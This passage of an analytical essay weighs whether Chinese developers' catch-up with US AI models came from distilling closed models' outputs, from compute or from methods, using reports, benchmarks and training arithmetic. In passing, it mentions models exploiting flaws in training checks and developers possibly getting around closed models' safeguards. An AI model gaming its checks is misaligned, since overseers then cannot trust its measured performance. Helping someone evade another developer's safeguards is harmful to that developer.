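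The reported numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of distillation, including Xiaomi, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives Alibaba's total as 151 million exchanges, which may include those reported in June. Only one distillation case involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class. Yet by November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on one index and matched Mythos 5 on some cyber tests. Moonshot could have used answers from these models without Anthropic detecting it, or after the report's period ended in August. If it did neither, it reached that level without much direct help from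 them.

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders can't check its logs. Anthropic also sells a competing product and uses the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry says US officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

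### From collection to catch-up

Even if the counts are all right, they measure how much text followers collected, not how much their models improved. US officials draw much stronger conclusions. In a September 2026 advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA describe distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed that, telling Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

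*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American policy organisation SCSP, favours stronger protection for American models but is more cautious about cause and effect. It combines Anthropic's February and June figures into a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, but accepts that Chinese developers have made real engineering gains and that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate those gains from the effect of distillation.

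SCSP's own chart gives a reason to doubt that distillation at the scale reported in 2026 was the main cause of the catch-up. It shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the ECI falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then growing to about 9 by November 2025 (all values are approximate readings from the graph). Most of the narrowing came before or around the start of the activity described by the security agencies, and long before Alibaba's campaign of 2026. If distillation on that scale had been the main cause, we would expect the gap to have shrunk most as the collection grew. Followers may, however, have used American models earlier without anyone reporting it. OpenAI, for one, accused DeepSeek of obtaining o1's hidden reasoning to train R1.

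The Chinese papers that Reuters found also describe fairly modest uses. In one from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, which was then nearly two years old, to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. They then trained a smaller model to do the planning. Such projects reproduce selected skills in cheaper systems, but they are little evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek trains a flagship model.

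Some researchers look for traces of distillation in models' writing. They count the words and phrases each model uses unusually often, then group models with similar patterns into a kind of family tree. Epoch AI notes that one such tree could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. The method can detect a shared influence but can't measure what a model gained from it. Models can also pick up one another's phrases from the large amount of AI-written text now on the web.

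### Why reinforcement learning needs a model's own attempts

Lambert's main objection to claims that distillation has a large effect is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, and a developer can't use another model's attempts for that. Generating attempts also takes most of the compute. A follower can buy worked examples cheaply through an API, but it still has to generate the attempts on its own chips, which is a much larger job.

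The reason is mathematical. The developer wants to raise the average reward, where the reward R(y) might be 1 if an attempt y passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes attempt y, the parameters should move in the direction

average of R(y) × ∇log π(y), over attempts the model writes itself

The term ∇log π(y) is the change in the parameters that makes y more likely. If a different model wrote the attempts with probabilities μ(y), the software would have to correct for the difference by multiplying each term by π(y)/μ(y). An API customer usually doesn't know μ(y). Even if the customer did, the correction wouldn't work for long attempts, because it multiplies one factor for every token. If the follower's model assigns each token a probability 1% lower than the stronger model did, the ratio after 5,000 tokens is 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²², so the attempt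 would have practically no effect on the parameters.

A stronger model's solutions mostly show what to do after a series of correct steps, so they contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. A weaker model needs to practise recovering from its own mistakes. Even if it has only a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will make at least one mistake in 63% of tasks with 100 steps.

Beren Millidge developed the objection further in June 2026, arguing that followers use other models' answers mostly to get their own models started, and that the main gains in ability come from the reinforcement learning afterwards. He concluded that losing access to American models would not hold Chinese developers back very much. DeepSeek had already trained R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model, without this first step.

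Millidge agrees with Patel that data drives progress but denies that followers depend on a rival's API to get it. In his account, American companies also learn from someone else's answers, but they pay human experts to write them. Chinese companies mostly copy models because it is faster and much cheaper. China has plenty of experts in mathematics, science and medicine, and its developers could hire them if they had to. Millidge's company, Zyphra, also prefers to train on other models' outputs, so he knows the trade-off first-hand but has an interest in the practice remaining respectable.

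### What a good start saves

Followers may be able to manage without borrowed answers and still save a great deal of compute by using them. Many reinforcement learning methods, including DeepSeek's, compare several attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts in a group fail, the software has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of p, the share of groups that contain both passes and failures is

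1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The share of useful groups rises from 8% at a 1% success rate to 83% at 20%. If borrowed solutions raise the initial success rate from 1% to 20%, the developer needs about one-eleventh as many attempts for each useful comparison.

That saving applies only at the beginning. A model without borrowed solutions also reaches 20% eventually, and from then on both models learn at a similar rate. If reaching 20% would have taken a tenth of its reinforcement learning budget, the borrowed solutions save at most that tenth. On tasks where the model never succeeds on its own, they could make learning possible.

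Millidge thinks developers rarely get stuck at this early stage. If a model solves a task only very occasionally, they can have it make many attempts, train it on the successes and repeat, though this uses extra compute. He thinks it is harder to build environments that are varied enough, stop models from exploiting flaws in the checks, and deal with checkers that make mistakes. Developers have to solve these problems themselves, no matter who wrote the first examples.

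But an API can help with some of them too. Anthropic says followers use prompts either to collect good responses or to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. A follower's model must produce its own attempts at the tasks, but a closed model can create the tasks and, as in DeepSeek's case, grade the results. The objection Lambert and Millidge raise applies fully to copying solutions but much less to creating tasks and grading.

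An API can also make up for a shortage of chips. A company with money but too few chips can pay to generate synthetic data on its rival's servers, which leaves more of its own chips for training. Lambert considers this one of the few ways for Chinese developers to get more compute, and notes that American researchers do it too. It saves chips even if the closed model's answers contain nothing that the follower's model couldn't learn without them.

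The teacher can also be an open-weight model. Millidge notes that Chinese developers also learn from one another's models, and anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can see its full reasoning. Lambert says there are now plenty of models to learn from for mathematics. But followers still seem to prefer some teachers to others. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

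## What happens without access to stronger models

If followers depend on a closed model's answers, a developer that trains without them should do clearly worse. The ideal experiment would have two equal teams train the same flagship model, with only one using a closed model's answers, but nobody has published one. The closest evidence comes from companies that trained without those answers or are now losing access to them.

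### Reasoning without a teacher

The simplest case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025 alongside R1. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained V3 model, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. A program rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a fixed layout. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that R1 reached 79.8% after fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions and several further stages of training. R1-Zero's solutions were also hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through.

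The starting score helps explain why this worked. If all problems were equally hard, a model that solves 15.6% of them would get both passes and failures in about three quarters of its groups of eight attempts, so it would have plenty to learn from at the start. Some of that early ability may have come indirectly from OpenAI. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. But the data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so V3 can't have learned o1's way of reasoning from it.

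Microsoft has since done the same on a larger scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens. Training took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Microsoft used no synthetic text in pretraining, tried to filter AI-written pages out of its web data, and gave the model no examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Microsoft considers it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

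Microsoft replaced the teacher model with problems whose answers it could check. It collected more than five million science and mathematics problems from textbooks, papers, forums, competition archives and vendors, and added 160,000 programming problems with test cases. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the software drops the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the attempts succeed. Otherwise the model makes 128 attempts in all, and trains on them only if between 10% and 80% succeed. As the model improves, harder problems come into that range. This method doesn't require solutions from another model, but the developer needs enough problems at every level of difficulty.

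The process was expensive, and early runs sometimes collapsed because of small numerical errors. Microsoft then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on about a million successful solutions from the earlier run and continued training from there. It used the same technique to transfer progress to newer pretrained models. So a company without a stronger model to learn from has to pay to develop these abilities itself the first time, but it doesn't have to start over with each new model.

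Microsoft's model still had some help from existing ones. Its training data includes web pages from as late as September 2025, when other models' written reasoning was already common online, and no filter catches all of it. Language models extracted the problems from books, rewrote multiple-choice questions and tried to solve the resulting problems to find wrong answer keys. AI judges graded some of the model's answers. Other followers use closed models' APIs for these jobs, among others. The scores are also a poor measure of how far behind Microsoft is, because a contest on which a model scores 97% can't distinguish it from better ones.

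Microsoft also borrowed methods from other developers, as we would expect if the methods explanation is right. Its reinforcement learning algorithm and first reasoning prompt came from DeepSeek's papers, its attention pattern from Google's Gemma 3, and part of its mixture-of-experts design from NVIDIA. The five million problems are consistent with the view that data matters, but not with the claim that followers need an API to get it.

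R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 show that strong reasoning doesn't require training on a closed model's answers, but they don't show how much time such training saves. Microsoft AI acknowledges that models acquire abilities faster by imitation, but avoids it because it expects those abilities to be less robust and harder to steer. MAI-Thinking-1 appeared 17 months after R1, but it was the first reasoning model Microsoft built in-house, so the delay may be due more to a late start than to the lack of a stronger model to imitate.

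### Learning from an open-weight teacher

The American company Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026, one day before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that post-training, the final phase of training, used data generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines used this data for the initial fine-tuning. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling itself made more than 30 million attempts, according to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*. The mixture-of-experts design came from DeepSeek-V3, according to weijinresearch's *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*.

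When Thinking Machines launched Inkling, it said the model was not the strongest available, open or closed, as Willison noted. Kimi K3 became the strongest open-weight model when Moonshot released its weights. US officials accuse Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. If they are right, Patel's explanation would be that Moonshot built a better model than Thinking Machines because it had a stronger model to learn from.

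But Moonshot also had Kimi K2.5, so what Thinking Machines borrowed gave it no advantage over Moonshot, which had the experience of several earlier models. Inkling is also smaller than Kimi K3, with 975 billion parameters to K3's 2.8 trillion, although their active parameter counts are closer, at 41 billion and about 50 billion. Inkling's 45 trillion pretraining tokens imply about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for Kimi K2.5, so a lack of pretraining compute probably doesn't explain Inkling's modest results. According to Axios, Thinking Machines was aiming for a model that customers could adapt, not for the top of the benchmarks.

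Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, attributes the difference to people. In a November podcast quoted by Interconnects, he said that Moonshot's researchers are probably as good as those at the leading American companies, while Thinking Machines is not as good as Moonshot. He added that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have regularly fallen behind the best Chinese models despite spending more. If he is right, that counts against a simple version of the compute explanation and against the view that methods spread easily to anyone who reads the papers.

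The investment firm Sequoia argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that Western developers are legally allowed to train on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models but not on those of GPT or Claude. They therefore have to reproduce what closed models can do or wait until a Chinese model can do it. On this view, distillation explains a meaningful part of the Chinese lead over American open-weight models, though not all of it.

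The lags fit this account fairly well. According to Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, American open-weight models have usually been eight to nine months behind the best closed ones, and Chinese models four to six. A wait of three or four months for a Chinese teacher model would produce that difference, but so would a shortage of experienced researchers.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, trails closed models by six months, and is the first recent American open-weight model to come close to the usual lag of Chinese models. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon (2026) compared it with other models on tests including DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks, and private tasks from Amazon's own businesses.

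| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3% | 61.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2% | 67.9% | 80.8% |
| Ergo | open | 74.2% | 21.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9% | 35.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 69.2% | 6.3% | 55.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small | open | 67.3% | 2.9% | 51.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 69.5% | 5.7% | 44.3% |
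| Mistral Large 4 | open | 59.1% | 3.1% | 39.4% |

Ergo and the French Mistral Large 4 are about the same size, and closed developers' terms bind both Amazon and Mistral, yet Ergo leads by 26 points on the private tasks. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro differ by only seven points. If Amazon and Mistral both kept to those terms, something other than access to closed models explains most of the gap between their models. Amazon had an obvious advantage on tasks from its own businesses, even though it kept those tasks out of training. But Ergo also leads Mistral's model by 15 points on DeepSWE.

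Ergo scores lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro on both tests that Amazon did not create. Lambert and Brand describe Kimi as a much larger model, so size could explain the gap without any difference in teachers.

### Chinese developers with data of their own

Comparing Chinese developers with one another avoids differences in law and location. The newsletter Interconnected divides them into independent companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and teams inside large firms, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo. It argues that the independent companies train on closed models' answers because they lack good data. Teams inside large firms can use data from the rest of the business and need such answers less.

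According to Interconnected, China has no full-fledged counterpart to Scale, Surge or Mercor. Researchers at one Chinese developer had tried local data vendors and found the quality poor. This qualifies the argument that Chinese companies could simply hire their own experts, because somebody would first have to organise them. Interconnected describes this as a fairly easy problem to solve, since the business has low margins and few barriers to entry. It predicts that a complete loss of access to stronger models would cause a temporary setback, mostly for the independents.

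Its evidence was that Anthropic had accused three independent developers and no large firms, but Anthropic has since accused two large firms, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Either the data a large firm gets from its other businesses is a poor substitute for Claude's answers, or access to Claude was so cheap that even developers with plenty of data used it.

Data from a parent company has not given large firms better models than those of independent developers. Tunguz, a venture investor, notes that Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The two companies were working at a similar scale, but two independent developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, made the strongest open-weight models of 2026. The comparison can't show how an independent developer would do without closed models' answers, because Anthropic says both the large firms and the independents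 used them.

### Skills that closed developers restrict

Closed developers block some requests even from paying customers, especially requests for help with cyberattacks. If followers learn mainly from a closed model's answers, their models should be unusually weak at the tasks it refuses. Kimi K3 at first seemed to fit this prediction. Its general performance was within three points of Claude Fable 5's, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, but it did much worse in a joint British and American test of cyber skills.

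*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, a model has to work through a series of milestones, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models reached the last milestone on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

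The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this to distillation. Customers normally cannot get the answers that score 76%, so a training set collected from Claude would contain few of them. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to improve Kimi K3.

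Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5 in training Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, US export controls took it off the market from 12 June to 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had less than four weeks of access, enough for a late round of fine-tuning but not much more. It could have used older Claude models for longer, and those also refuse many cyber requests.

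A gap of this size doesn't need a special explanation. The odds of success implied by a score of 76.2% are about seven times those implied by Kimi K3's 32.2%. In spring, CAISI had found that GPT-5.5's odds of success were fourteen times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged over tasks that mostly had nothing to do with hacking. The two ratios are only roughly comparable because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, but they suggest that Kimi K3 was no further behind on exploits than DeepSeek V4 Pro had been on CAISI's broader set of tasks.

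Kimi K3's score of zero at the last milestone is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may simply have been less reliable at long chains of reasoning. Suppose a complete exploit has five stages. A model that passes each stage 87% of the time completes half of its exploits (0.87⁵), and one that passes each stage 50% of the time completes 3%. With 41 flaws to exploit, the second model would complete no exploits about a quarter of the time.

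One security tester quoted in thezvi's *On Kimi K3* leaned towards that explanation and had seen the same weakness in other open-weight models. Another found Kimi K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of the team's security tests and could not see how anyone would remove cyber skills while leaving coding skills intact. On one private benchmark, however, Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.5.

Biology provides a second check, because Fable also refuses many biology requests. Fable declined most of the questions on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology. Kimi K3 scored higher on the test than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, thezvi reports. Moonshot could hardly have got this ability from Fable, though it could have learned from another closed model that does answer such questions.

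Later models are the strongest evidence against the restricted-output explanation. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in September, and Interconnects judged in October that it had crossed the threshold of cyber ability set by Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests. These results came within about four months of Kimi K3's release, while closed developers were still blocking cyber-related requests. Some open-weight developers may have found ways around the safeguards, but exploits are also well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attack worked. Restricted outputs may have delayed Kimi K3's progress a little, but they did not keep open-weight developers from acquiring the skill.

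### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Closed developers have recently tried harder to cut off followers' access to their models. Anthropic published a post on its defences against distillation on 12 October 2026, and OpenAI published one on 20 November. A US rule on remote use of chips took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These companies had used such centres abroad to get round the ban on importing the chips.

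Reuters reported in November that Z.ai was behind schedule and that Moonshot expected longer intervals between releases. Moonshot's expectation is about chips, so it doesn't show that followers suffer without closed models' answers. People familiar with the company said the interval between major releases would double, to a year or more, if it lost access to overseas data centres entirely.

Longer intervals between major releases increase the average lag even if each new model catches up as far as the last one did. If a follower releases a major model every six months, its best model is three months old on average. If it releases one every twelve months, the average age is six months, which adds three months to the average lag. The compute explanation predicts about the same increase when a follower's computing power halves relative to the leaders'.

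The delays can't yet show which restriction matters more, because the two came within weeks of each other. A training run takes about three months, so Moonshot had finished Kimi K3.1 Pro before either restriction could have affected it much. Z.ai could also be late for unrelated reasons. Comparing developers may not help much, because independent companies probably depend more than Alibaba on both closed models' answers and rented chips, so either restriction should hurt them more.

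A cleaner test could come if China limited overseas access to its advanced models, which Chinese authorities have discussed, according to a Reuters report cited by Sequoia. Companies such as Thinking Machines would then lose access to new versions of their open-weight teachers but keep their chips. If their models still improved as fast as before, a stronger teacher would seem to matter little. However, an effect might take a year or more to appear, because the companies could keep using the versions they had already downloaded.

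The three explanations of the catch-up predict different effects from each restriction alone, but the difference is smaller than it first seems, because Ho, who defends the compute explanation, also expects followers to save compute by using rivals' outputs. If those outputs let followers use a third of the compute, losing that saving would add roughly four to five months to the lag, by the earlier calculation for a chip shortage. The timing of the change and the skills affected may therefore distinguish the explanations better than the size of the change.

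| Explanation | API access ends, chips remain available | Chips become scarcer, API access remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data from closed models drives the catch-up | The lag grows as closed models gain new skills, first in agent work. It stops growing if followers find other sources of data, such as hired experts. | The lag changes little at first, because followers can still buy worked solutions. It grows later for skills that need many attempts by the follower's own model. |
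| Training methods drive the catch-up | The lag hardly changes, because papers, released weights and experienced staff remain available. | The lag grows moderately, because followers can run fewer experiments. New methods that save compute make up for part of the loss. |
| Computing power sets the gap | The lag rises once, by four to five months if closed models' answers had saved two thirds of the compute, and then levels off. | The lag grows by two to three months each time followers' compute halves relative to the leaders', across all skills. |
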